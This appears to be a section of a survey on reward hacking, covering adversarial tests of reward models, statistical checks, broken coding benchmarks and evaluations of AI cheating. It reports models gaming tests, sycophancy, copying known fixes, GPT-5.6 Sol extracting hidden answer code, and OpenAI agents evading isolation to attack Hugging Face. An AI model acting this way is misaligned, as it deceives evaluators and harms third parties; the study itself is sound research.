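The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on three forms of reward hacking: padding, gaming the tests in coding tasks, and sycophancy, in which the model drops a correct answer because the user disagrees.

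| Training | Sycophancy | Average length (tokens) | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None after fine-tuning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Original reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Original reward model with Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

The Auditor may have an advantage over retraining the reward model because it had already trained against a series of Hackers that were trying to evade it. Beigi and colleagues instead credit the fact that the Auditor acts throughout the policy's training, whereas a retrained reward model is "a one-time fix" that a policy can eventually get around. Their explanation is less convincing because the Auditor is also frozen during that training, so a policy could in principle learn to get around it too.

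The Auditor's reported error rates were between 4 and 9 per cent for both exploits and other answers, depending on the task. Error rates that low imply an AUC of at least 0.85 on the same answers, but the reported AUCs for the three tasks are between 0.79 and 0.84. The error rates and AUCs must therefore come from different test sets, and the Auditor evidently does worse on some answers than its error rates suggest. False alarms also matter more when exploits are rare. With error rates of 5 per cent and one exploit per 100 answers, only about 16 per cent of flagged answers would be exploits.

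An Auditor trained on sycophancy also detected padding well, and one trained on padding detected sycophancy well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.77. Detection transferred less well between either of these and code gaming, with AUCs of only 0.55 to 0.62. An Auditor trained on sycophancy still reduced code gaming from 61 to 48 per cent, but one trained on code gaming reduced it to 20 per cent. Attacks also transferred. When a Hacker was trained only to game code, its rate of sycophancy rose from 36 to 59 per cent.

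### Corrupting one step at a time

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, not just the final answer. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains one against a generator that rewrites a correct step in a mathematical solution, trying to introduce an error that the reward model will miss. The generator gets 1 point if the new step is wrong and the reward model accepts it, 0 if the step is wrong and the reward model rejects it, and −1 if the step is still correct. The reward model gets 1 point for each correct classification and −1 for each mistake. Training alternates between the two models, and half of the reward model's examples are correct steps, so it can't succeed by rejecting everything.

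The generator's errors became subtler over time. In one problem, a die has faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, the odd numbers double, and if it is even, the even numbers halve. The question is how likely a 2 is on the second roll. Early in training, the generator miscounted the odd faces. Later it worked out correctly that the chance of a 2 is 1/3 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one, but then took the simple average, 1/4. Even rolls are twice as likely as odd ones, so the correct answer is 2/9.

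A program judges the generator's step by comparing it with a reference step. It discards steps that are too similar to the reference or too far from it, then checks whether the algebra and numbers agree, whether units are consistent, and whether the conditions of any theorem hold. Its verdict is more independent than those in the other two methods because neither player influences it. The program can still wrongly flag a correct step that differs from the reference, for instance one that states another true equation. The generator would then earn a point whenever the reward model rightly accepted that step.

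Juneja and colleagues tested the reward model by using it to guide four language models on five mathematics benchmarks. They claim an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the best earlier process reward model, and 5.3 points on JEEBench, whose problems are unlike those used in training. The gains calculated from their individual scores are smaller, about 2.3 points on average and 3.1 on JEEBench. The largest average gain, about 5 points, is on OlympiadBench, which is also unlike the training problems, and there is no average gain on the benchmark most like them.

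These problems are new, but the solutions were attempts at correct answers, so the results don't show how the reward model would hold up against a different adversary. Its known failures suggest that its robustness depends on what the generator happened to find. It accepted a solution that applied the alternating series test to a series whose signs don't alternate at every term, and another that applied Jensen's inequality outside the range where the function is concave. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator rarely produced steps that violate a theorem's conditions. The program could check for such errors, but only in the steps that the generator wrote.

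### What an empty search shows

If one in a million of a policy's outputs is an exploit, the chance that n random draws contain none is (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ, so a tester needs about 3 million draws for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. A guided search that finds an exploit once in a thousand draws on average needs only about 3,000 for the same chance.

A hit confirmed by the judge is equally good evidence whether it came from a random or a guided draw. But after 3 million random draws without a hit, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the policy's failure rate is at most about one in a million. After 3,000 guided draws without a hit, the tester can be equally confident that the searcher's hit rate is at most one in a thousand, but that alone does not bound the policy's failure rate.

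Relating the two requires the searcher's own probabilities. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the policy produces output y, and q(y) the probability that the searcher does, with prompts drawn in the same way for both. The policy's failure rate is then

the average, over the searcher's draws, of [ π₀(y)/q(y) if y is a failure, and 0 otherwise ].

Suppose that, for every failure y, the policy's probability of producing it, π₀(y), is at most M times the searcher's probability, q(y). The policy's failure rate is then at most M times the searcher's. If n draws from the searcher contain no failures, the policy's failure rate is at most about 3M/n, with 95 per cent confidence. For example, if the searcher is at least a thousand times as likely as the policy to produce each failure, M is 1/1,000, and 3,000 draws without a failure give a bound of about one in a million. Random sampling from the policy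 would need about 3 million draws without a failure to give the same bound.

But suppose there are two kinds of failure, and the searcher produces gibberish a thousand times as often as the policy does and subtly wrong proofs only a hundredth as often. M is now 100, and the bound after 3,000 draws without a failure is 10 per cent. If the searcher never produces subtly wrong proofs, M is infinite and there is no bound.

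Pathmanathan and Huang's search has this problem because it picks a single token at every step, so it can reach only one answer per prompt from each language model. If a trained adversary samples its tokens, the tester can compute its probabilities but can't check the ratio on failures that nobody has found. The tester can guarantee a bound by taking half of the draws from the policy itself. Then q is never less than half of π₀, M is at most 2, and the bound is at most 6/n, regardless of what the guided half covers. With 3,000 draws, the bound is at most one in 500. A very low bound would therefore still require about one to two times as many draws as random sampling.

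The same distinction matters in predicting what training will exploit. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied AI judges that grade mathematics and sometimes mark a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:" as correct. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from a small language model matched any of 14 such patterns, so they added the patterns to the model's fine-tuning data to make them common enough to study. They then multiplied how often the model produced each pattern by how often the judge accepted it. A pattern that makes up 4 per cent of answers and that the judge accepts 20 per cent of the time yields about 2 undeserved rewards per 256 answers, while one that makes up 0.3 per cent and is accepted 90 per cent of the time yields about 0.7.

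In all 12 main runs where the model came to exploit the judge, the first pattern it exploited had the highest product, but it was the pattern the judge accepted most often in only 6. An adversarial search that looks only for the reward model's worst mistakes may therefore find real counterexamples but miss the ones that training would reach first.

### Finding, patching and searching again

The natural response to a counterexample is to repair the proxy and search again, which can bring large improvements. In *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), hardening an AI judge cut the number of wrong answers it accepted during a policy's training from an average of 655 to 42 over ten runs. Those that remained were coherent but mistaken solutions instead of gibberish.

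If a searcher of fixed strength needs far more draws to find an exploit after a repair than before, exploits of the kind it looks for have become harder to find. Suppose a judge has two loopholes, one that the searcher hits once in a thousand draws and another that it hits once in a million. After the more common one is closed, the searcher needs about a thousand times as many draws to find an exploit. If the judge instead has a thousand loopholes that the searcher hits once in a million draws each, closing one barely changes the number of draws needed, and the tester learns that repairing them one at a time won't work.

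In an example from Lyu and colleagues, closing a loophole delayed exploitation only briefly. In two runs, they repeated training after blocking the pattern that the model had exploited first. The model switched to a different pattern, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 training steps later than before, in runs of 300 steps. In two other runs, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often but the model had not exploited first, and the model exploited the same pattern as before. Repairing the flaw that looks worst may therefore have no effect on training.

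Repairs can also make a proxy worse. When Pathmanathan and Huang fine-tuned their existing reward model on the counterexamples alone, its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 68.8 to about 52 per cent, which is close to guessing. Training a new model on the old and new data together avoided this. Repairs can create new reversals as well, as with the cleaning robot, so each round needs both ordinary tests and a new search for counterexamples.

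Small test sets make progress hard to judge. *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning? (2026)* reports a 29 per cent advantage in robustness on 18 adversarial cases. The advantage became a slight deficit on 29 cases, so a designer who had stopped at 18 would have kept a method that didn't help.

Juneja and colleagues prove that their game has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. They do not claim that their training finds it, so the cycle may not end by itself. Even at an equilibrium, the generator may still fool the reward model some of the time. The equilibrium also depends on what the generator can write and what it is rewarded for writing, so a larger generator, or one that started from different text, would define a different game.

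A search that finds nothing can therefore mean that few exploits are left or that the searcher is too weak, and repeating the same search won't show which. A tester can learn more by keeping one kind of searcher out of the repair process and using it only on the finished proxy. If this searcher still finds exploits easily, the repairs have mostly made the proxy robust to the searchers used during repair. If it finds none, the designer has better evidence of robustness, but a different searcher might still succeed. In practice, designers stop when they expect another search to use more resources than it would save.

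## Held-out tests and distributional checks

The usual check on a reward model is its accuracy on held-out data, which is much simpler than an adversarial search. Designers collect pairs of answers that people or other judges have ranked, train the reward model on most of the pairs, and set the rest aside. Accuracy is the share of the held-out pairs that the reward model ranks the same way the judge did.

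Held-out pairs show when a reward model has only memorised its training data. But they come from the same source as the training pairs, so they can't reveal a fault the two sets share. If the judges favoured long answers throughout, a reward model that learned to favour length will do well on the held-out pairs because of that fault. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which AI research agents find shortcuts in a dataset, such as choosing the most frequent answer in mathematics, that work just as well on the held-out part.

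Even if every label is right, the held-out answers stop being typical of the policy's answers as training on the reward model changes the policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, warn that accuracy on a standard benchmark can mislead for this reason, since during training the reward model scores only the policy's current answers to the training prompts. Training also moves the policy towards answers that the reward model scores highly, including the ones it overrates.

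### How optimisation magnifies a rare flaw

Many training methods maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy π₀. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, use a known formula for the best policy under this penalty:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Here r(y) is the proxy reward of output y, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The formula holds because, for any policy π, the average reward minus the penalty equals β log Z − β × KL(π, π*). The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when π is π*.

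Suppose one in 10,000 of the starting policy's answers has a flaw that raises its reward model score. These answers score 10β more than the rest, which all score the same. Since exp(10) is about 22,000, the flawed answers get a weight of 0.0001 × 22,000, or 2.2, against 0.9999 for everything else. They therefore make up about 69 per cent of the optimised policy's answers.

A sample of 1,000 held-out answers will miss a flaw that affects one answer in 10,000, like the exploit discussed earlier, about 90 per cent of the time. Even if one flawed answer turns up, the average barely changes, because a reward model that handles the other 999 correctly still scores 99.9 per cent.

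The result is very sensitive to the strength of the penalty:

| Proxy advantage of the flaw | Factor exp(advantage/β) | Share after optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| 5β | 148 | 1.5% |
| 8β | 2,981 | 23% |
| 10β | 22,026 | 69% |
| 12β | 162,755 | 94% |

Halving β turns an advantage of 5β into one of 10β, which raises the flawed share from 1.5 to 69 per cent without any change to the reward model. The share stays below 5 per cent at an advantage of 10β only if the flaw initially appears in fewer than about 2.4 answers per million. A tester would need about 1.25 million answers without the flaw to be 95 per cent confident that it is that rare.

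An advantage of 10β can be small in practice. On the scale that reward models usually learn, a lead of d points means that a judge prefers the higher-scoring answer with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d)). In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained policies with β = 0.05, so 10β was half a point. If training uses the raw scores, a flawed answer has that advantage when the reward model predicts just a 62 per cent chance that a judge would prefer it.

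The formula gives the result of perfect optimisation, but real training may stop far short of that. As in Countdown-Code, a short training run may never sample a rare flaw. Best-of-n sampling can multiply an answer's probability by at most n, so choosing the best of 16 answers would raise the flawed share only from 0.01 to 0.16 per cent. A reward model could therefore be safe for best-of-16 sampling but unsafe for long training.

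### Accuracy as a predictor

Malik and colleagues tested how well accuracy predicts a reward model's usefulness. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains, including mathematics, factual accuracy and safety. In most domains the reward model must pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25 per cent. About 70 per cent of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, so the reward models are less likely to have been trained on them.

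In one study, 113 reward models were used to choose the best of 16 answers from the same language model on tests of mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other skills. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of the answers they chose. This is good evidence that benchmark accuracy is a useful guide when selecting a reward model for best-of-n sampling.

Accuracy was much less informative about policy-gradient training, which adjusts the policy step by step towards higher reward. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models, starting from a language model that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality, averaging around 60. Some of the highest-scoring reward models, which were built from a different line of language models than the policy, often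 failed to improve it at all. Training the reward model and the policy on mismatched prompts also lowered the results. Malik and colleagues therefore advise designers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

The limit on best-of-n partly explains the contrast, because the best of 16 answers always comes from the distribution that the benchmark roughly represents. It does not explain why the reward model's lineage matters so much. The experiment also can't show how badly each reward model would fail under long training, because the researchers reported the best checkpoint from each setting, so a policy that improved and then collapsed would be scored at its peak.

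Accuracy counts how many pairs a reward model puts in the right order, but Razin and colleagues show that training also depends on how far apart the scores are. They measure this spread by the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over the policy's own answers to a prompt. They prove that, however accurate the reward model is, the time needed to raise any reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3 as the variance shrinks.

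For example, suppose a policy gives two answers equally often. If the better answer scores 1 point more, the variance is 0.25. If it scores 0.001 points more, the variance is a million times smaller, so the lower bound on training time is 100 times larger. The ranking is correct in both cases. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 would fix this example, but it doesn't help when a reward model separates terrible answers from decent ones and gives nearly equal scores to everything the policy produces. The same reward model can therefore work well for training one policy and badly for another, and a benchmark that doesn't take the policy into account can't be used to predict which will happen.

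An inaccurate reward model can also produce a good policy. If a reward model ranks the best of 1,000 answers first and all the others in exactly the wrong order, it ranks only 0.2 per cent of pairs correctly, namely those that include the best answer. A policy that fully optimises it will still give the best answer. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model with accuracy about this low can raise the true reward faster than a perfectly accurate one. In their experiments, with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a proxy sometimes worked better than training on the true reward because the proxy separated the policy's answers more clearly.

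These results don't show that accurate reward models get hacked, because slow learning is not a divergence between proxy and objective. But a proxy with perfect accuracy on single outputs can still diverge from the objective, as the proxy (0, 1.5, 2) did in the three-action example.

### Averages that hide the failure

A failure can also grow while accuracy is high and performance is improving. Luo and colleagues trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer, a reward model that scores each attempt from camera images. Before this training, the robot succeeded in 17.2 per cent of attempts. In another 14.1 per cent, it opened the upper drawer instead. Most of the remaining attempts achieved little.

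Robometer gave a random success a higher score than a random failure 85 per cent of the time. Against wrong-drawer failures alone, the figure was 54 per cent, close to guessing. The overall figure is a weighted average:

overall = λ × (successes against wrong-drawer failures) + (1 − λ) × (successes against other failures),

where λ is the share of failures that opened the wrong drawer, or about 0.17 here. The figure for other failures must then be about 91 per cent. If every wrong-drawer attempt had outscored every success, the overall figure would still have been about 76 per cent.

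After training on Robometer's scores, the robot's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points and its wrong-drawer failure rate rose by 10.9. When the reward was instead the simulator's own measure of task completion, the changes were 13.9 and 1.6 points. The pattern also appeared with a second reward model and on a physical robot, where the wrong-drawer failure rate was 24 per cent after training on Robometer and 10 per cent after training on task completion.

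The reweighting formula explains why successes and wrong-drawer failures both became more common. When the penalty is strong and the policy moves only a little, a type of output becomes more common if its mean reward is above the mean over all outputs. Robometer's mean reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts. Optimisation therefore replaced low-scoring failures with both successes and wrong-drawer failures, even though Robometer rated successes slightly higher.

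Someone checking for the falling gold curve that Gao, Schulman and Hilton described would have found nothing wrong, because success rose. Whether the training helped overall depends on how bad it is to open the wrong drawer. If a success is worth 1, an ordinary failure 0 and a wrong-drawer failure −c, the average true reward changed by about 0.102 − 0.109c, which is positive only if c is below about 0.94. Using a gold measure that records only success sets c to zero, which treats opening the wrong drawer as no worse than an ordinary failure.

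Luo and colleagues turn the explanation into a check that designers can run before training. They run the starting policy, label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and compare the mean rewards. If wrong-object failures have a higher mean reward than the comparison group, training should make them more common. On the drawer task, the comparison group is all attempts. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube but often chose a cube by its position, so wrong stacks were compared with correct ones. The check predicted that training would increase wrong stacks in one of three arrangements. Wrong stacks rose from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two.

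The check predicted correctly in all nine studies, and the researchers made seven of the predictions before training. The studies cover only two tasks and share some policies and reward models, so they amount to fewer than nine independent confirmations. In a set of smaller experiments on the drawer task, the gap between the mean reward of wrong-drawer failures and the overall mean correlated at 0.80 with the later change in those failures. The standard measure of how well the reward model separates successes from wrong-drawer failures correlated at only 0.10 with that change.

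Comparing means can fail when optimisation is strong, because the highest scores then matter most. For example, a type of failure might make up 10 per cent of outputs. If 99 in 100 of these failures score β less than the other 90 per cent of outputs, and one in 100 scores 10β more, the mean for this type is below the overall mean. The check therefore does not flag it, but the formula predicts that it will make up about 96 per cent of the optimised policy's outputs. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the top of the reward distribution decides the outcome under strong optimisation. In two of their runs with a different training method, wrong-drawer failures became dominant and the success rate fell.

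The check can also find a failure only if someone has named it and the starting policy has produced it. Its largest sample was 512 attempts, which would miss the one-in-10,000 flaw from the earlier example 95 per cent of the time.

### Comparing distributions of scores

Optimisation changes the policy's answers, so a tester can compare proxy and gold scores on new answers as training proceeds. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi did this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) for a procedure designed to keep the reward model up to date. In each of four rounds, they collected new judgements on the latest policy's answers, retrained the reward model, and trained a policy on it. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the gold scores, and the basic proxies had 70 million.

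Wolf and colleagues argue that comparing average scores misses disagreements among the highest rewards, which have the most influence on training. They therefore compare the whole distribution of proxy scores with the whole distribution of gold scores, using answers to 2,000 unseen prompts. First they rescale both sets of scores to have mean 0 and variance 1. Then they calculate the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

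MMD² = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(g, g′)] − 2E[k(p, g)].

Here p and p′ are independent draws from the proxy scores, g and g′ are independent draws from the gold scores, and k is a similarity function that is 1 for equal scores and approaches 0 as the scores move apart. If the two distributions are the same, scores from different sets are on average as similar as scores from the same set, so the MMD is zero.

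In the first round, average gold reward fell below zero once the policy drifted beyond a KL divergence of about 200. In later rounds it stayed positive, at least when each round restarted from the original policy. In every round, the MMD fell at first and then rose as the policy drifted further, and it rose fastest in the first round. Retraining on fresh judgements therefore reduced the gap between proxy and gold reward but did not remove it, and the gains became small after about three rounds. Keeping all earlier judgements worked better than using only the newest.

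The MMD can miss even a complete reversal of the true ranking because it ignores which answer received which score. In the three-action example, suppose the policy chooses each action equally often. The true reward gives the actions scores of 0, 1 and 2, and the proxy gives them 2, 1 and 0. The two score distributions are identical, so the MMD is zero, while the STARC distance is at its maximum of 2. The proxy (0, 1.5, 2) ranks the actions correctly but has a positive MMD. A tester who has both scores for every answer can catch the reversal by calculating the correlation between them.

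The MMD is also not especially sensitive to the high-reward tail. If the two distributions agree on 99 per cent of their mass, MMD² can't exceed 0.0002, however much they differ in the remaining 1 per cent. With 2,000 answers, random variation in the estimate can be about that large. The method detects problems in the tail mainly when training has moved much of the policy there. A tester who wants an earlier warning could check the gold scores of the 20 answers with the highest proxy scores.

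Rescaling the scores separately at each checkpoint also removes differences in the mean. A uniform fall in gold reward then leaves the MMD unchanged, so the tester still needs the averages. Wolf and colleagues report both the MMD and the averages.

### Changing the form and keeping the content

An evaluator stress test needs no gold scores, which are expensive to collect for thousands of answers. It compares a proxy's scores for two versions of the same answer that differ in form, such as layout, length or tone, but have the same content. If the designer doesn't care about form, the two versions should score about the same.

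For instance, suppose the starting policy's answers average 2 points and the trained policy's average 5. A tester rewrites the trained policy's answers in the starting policy's plain style, and the average drops to 2.6. So 2.4 of the 3 points gained came from style. The two versions are equally good, so the tester can make a reversed pair by adding a factual error to the stylish one. If the error lowers the score by 1 point and the style still adds 2.4, the stylish wrong answer outscores the plain correct one.

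Luo and colleagues used the same idea on images. After each attempt, they returned every object that the instruction didn't mention to its original place in the simulator, rendered the final frames again and rescored them with Robometer. On the drawer task, the mean score fell from 0.64 to 0.61 for successful attempts and from 0.61 to 0.19 for wrong-drawer failures, so almost all of the failures' advantage had come from moving the wrong drawer. When the robot trained on the new scores, wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9 points, about the same as with the simulator's own reward. Rendering the frames again without moving anything did not help, which rules out the rendering as the cause.

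A complementary test changes an input's content but keeps its form. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. It identified the task as opening a drawer but failed to identify which drawer the instruction meant.

One domain of RewardBench 2 applies a related standard to questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Part of the score depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. A reward model would do badly if it preferred "red" to "green" by more than it preferred "green" to a wrong answer. A policy trained on that model would get much of its reward for choosing "red" rather than for being right.

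Stress tests detect rewards for features that shouldn't matter, but they miss faults in how the proxy scores content. For example, a confident false claim keeps its undeserved reward in any style. The tests also require rewrites that preserve meaning. If a rewrite accidentally removes a useful caveat, a lower score may be correct, so someone has to confirm that the two versions have the same meaning, which is usually easier than judging how good the answer is. As with attribute-based rewriting, someone also has to guess which features to vary.

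### Situations that separate the goal from the proxy

In ordinary data, a good proxy and the goal usually favor the same behavior, but a tester can build situations in which they differ. The best-known example is the CoinRun experiment in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021). Researchers trained an agent on 100,000 randomly generated levels of a video game, each with a coin at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it. Testing on more held-out levels of the original kind would not have revealed this problem, because any agent that reached the far right in those levels also got the coin.

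Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in 2, 3, 6 or 11 per cent of levels. The more often the coin moved during training, the less often the agents ran past it in the test. If the coin moves in 2 per cent of test levels, an agent that always runs to the right still collects it in at least 98 per cent of the levels it completes. The tester has to report results for the levels with a moved coin separately to see the problem.

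Two further experiments show how specific such a test is. In one, the agent learned to find a yellow gem in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star, so it had learned to look for the colour and not the shape. Moving the gem around the maze would not have revealed this, because the target would still have been a yellow gem. In the other, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, which required keys. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

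These are all cases of goal misgeneralisation, and Shah and colleagues later used the same test design. The design works equally well on proxies. In the cube-stacking task, Luo and colleagues swapped the positions of the correct cube and a similar reddish one. Robometer gave higher scores when the robot stacked the cube from one of the two positions, whether or not it was the correct cube. When the alternative cube was blue, the score depended more on which cube the robot stacked than on where the cube came from. A test with only a blue alternative would therefore have made Robometer look more reliable than it was.

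The checks in this section need different kinds of labels and miss different things:

| Check | Detects | Misses | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out pairs | Frequent ranking errors on answers like those tested | Rare flaws, and mistakes shared with the judge | A ranking for every pair |
| Mean reward by type of outcome | Named failures that optimisation will make more common | Failures that are unnamed or absent from the sample | A type for every output |
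| Maximum mean discrepancy | Different score distributions on the policy's current answers | Wrong rankings that leave the distribution unchanged | A score for every answer |
| Evaluator stress test | Reward for features that shouldn't matter | Faults in judging content | None, but someone must confirm that the content is the same |
| Situations that separate goal and proxy | Reliance on the cue that the tester separated | Cues that still coincide with the goal | The right outcome in each situation, known from its design |

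The timing of the labels also affects how many are needed. Luo and colleagues needed to label between 120 and 512 attempts before training, while a single training run contained 5,040. But labels from before training describe the starting policy, and fine-tuning can create behaviour that this policy never showed. A designer who trains long enough to change the policy substantially will have to collect new labels during training, as Wolf and colleagues did in each of their four rounds.

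## Divergence found in benchmarks and AI systems in use

People find many divergences only after relying on a proxy for months. The best-documented cases are in coding benchmarks, because anyone can compare the tests with the task descriptions.

### Tests that reject correct work

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can change code to resolve issues reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The proxy is whether the changed code passes all of a set of hidden tests, which the project's developers wrote for their own fix. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers assigned to each, and published the 500 it kept as SWE-bench Verified. AI developers then widely used this set to report progress.

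OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 of these problems. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 problems (59.4 per cent). In 49 of these, the tests required implementation details that the problem didn't specify. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the problem didn't mention.

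One problem, for example, requires making a diagram tool read the type hints in Python code. The project's own fix added a helper function, `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. A working fix that gives its function a different name fails before the tests check any behavior. Another problem describes one bug in a function that finds modular roots, but the original fix corrected three bugs, and the tests cover all three.

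A correct fix that the tests reject scores zero, the same as a wrong fix. This is a tie rather than a reversed pair, but such ties can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A correctly fixes two bugs and the tests reject both fixes, while model B correctly fixes one other bug and the tests accept it. The benchmark ranks B above A, although A fixed more bugs.

The figure of 59.4 per cent applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because its model o3 had not consistently solved them in 64 attempts. Tests that reject correct work make models fail, so the sample was bound to contain many of them. Across all 500 problems in the benchmark, the audit supports a minimum of 82 faulty ones, or 16.4 per cent. The sample was also poorly suited to finding tests that are too lenient, because o3 passes those consistently and the problems never enter the audit.

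### Passing without solving

If the 82 faulty problems were impossible to solve, no model could score above 83.6 per cent. The best reported score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, so models seemed close to that limit. But GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Those problems account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the six-month gain. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem statement did not explicitly require. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the parameter and the software version that had introduced it, which suggests that its training data included information about the fix.

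To test for such contamination, OpenAI had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems over up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the problem statement for at least some problems. Gemini reproduced details of both the fix and the problem statement when given little more than one problem's identifier.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that an automated filter screened all 731 public SWE-bench Pro tasks and flagged 286. AI agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 of these broken (27.4 per cent of the set), and a separate team of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimated that about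 30 per cent of the tasks were broken. This estimate describes the whole public set because the filter covered every task, but it leaves out any broken tasks that the filter missed.

OpenAI has an interest in blaming tests for its models' failures, so an outside check is useful. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, reports an audit that found 15 to 24 per cent of the cases unsolvable. OpenAI's count is higher partly because it includes tasks whose tests let incomplete fixes pass. The agents gave this as the main fault in 4.1 per cent of tasks and the engineers in 9.4 per cent. Without those tasks, OpenAI's two figures fall to about 23 and 25 per cent, close to the top of the other audit's range.

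The scores themselves show that models were passing broken tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro reached 80.3 per cent, or about 587 tasks. By the agents' count only 531 tasks are sound, so a model with that score passed at least 56 broken ones. Lenient tests account for at most about 30 of these. In the other 26 or more, the model must have got past a test or an instruction that should have stopped it, either by guessing an unstated requirement or by already having the answer. (The engineers' counts give at least 36 such tasks.)

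Models sometimes copied existing solutions to coding tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites an audit by the software company Cursor of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8. An AI auditor judged that 63 per cent of the successful attempts had retrieved a known fix. That percentage depends on the auditor's accuracy, but even if it were much too high, many attempts would still have copied a fix.

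Whether copying an existing fix exposes a fault in the proxy depends on the intended objective. A copied fix works as well as a new one for a project owner who wants the bug fixed, but it inflates the score for a researcher who wants to know how well the model would handle a new bug.

### One set of runs, three estimates

Sometimes evaluators recognise the counterexamples but must still decide how to treat them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, faced this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test set as over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

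METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated in the same set-up. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends on how METR scores the runs in which it detected cheating:

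| Cheating runs | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest. A simplified calculation shows how the same runs can give such different estimates. Suppose the odds of success halve whenever task length doubles, so that the horizon equals a task's length multiplied by the odds of success on it. Suppose also that on 16-hour tasks the model succeeds honestly in 40 per cent of runs, cheats in 50 per cent and fails in 10 per cent. If cheating counts as failure, the odds are 40 to 60 and the horizon is about 11 hours. If METR discards the cheating runs, the odds are 40 to 10 and the horizon is 64 hours. If cheating counts as success, the odds are 90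 to 10 and the horizon is 144 hours. The last two figures lie far beyond the longest task, so they depend on the assumed curve rather than on observed performance at those lengths.

Each rule also assumes something about how the model would have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model would have failed whenever it cheated, which probably makes the horizon too short. Discarding those runs assumes that it would have done about as well on them as on the rest, which is doubtful if models cheat more when they are stuck. Discarding them also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. All three rules count undetected cheating as success, so even 11.3 hours could be too high.

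METR considers none of the three a robust measure. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish, but reports that OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions.

### An attack aimed at the scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

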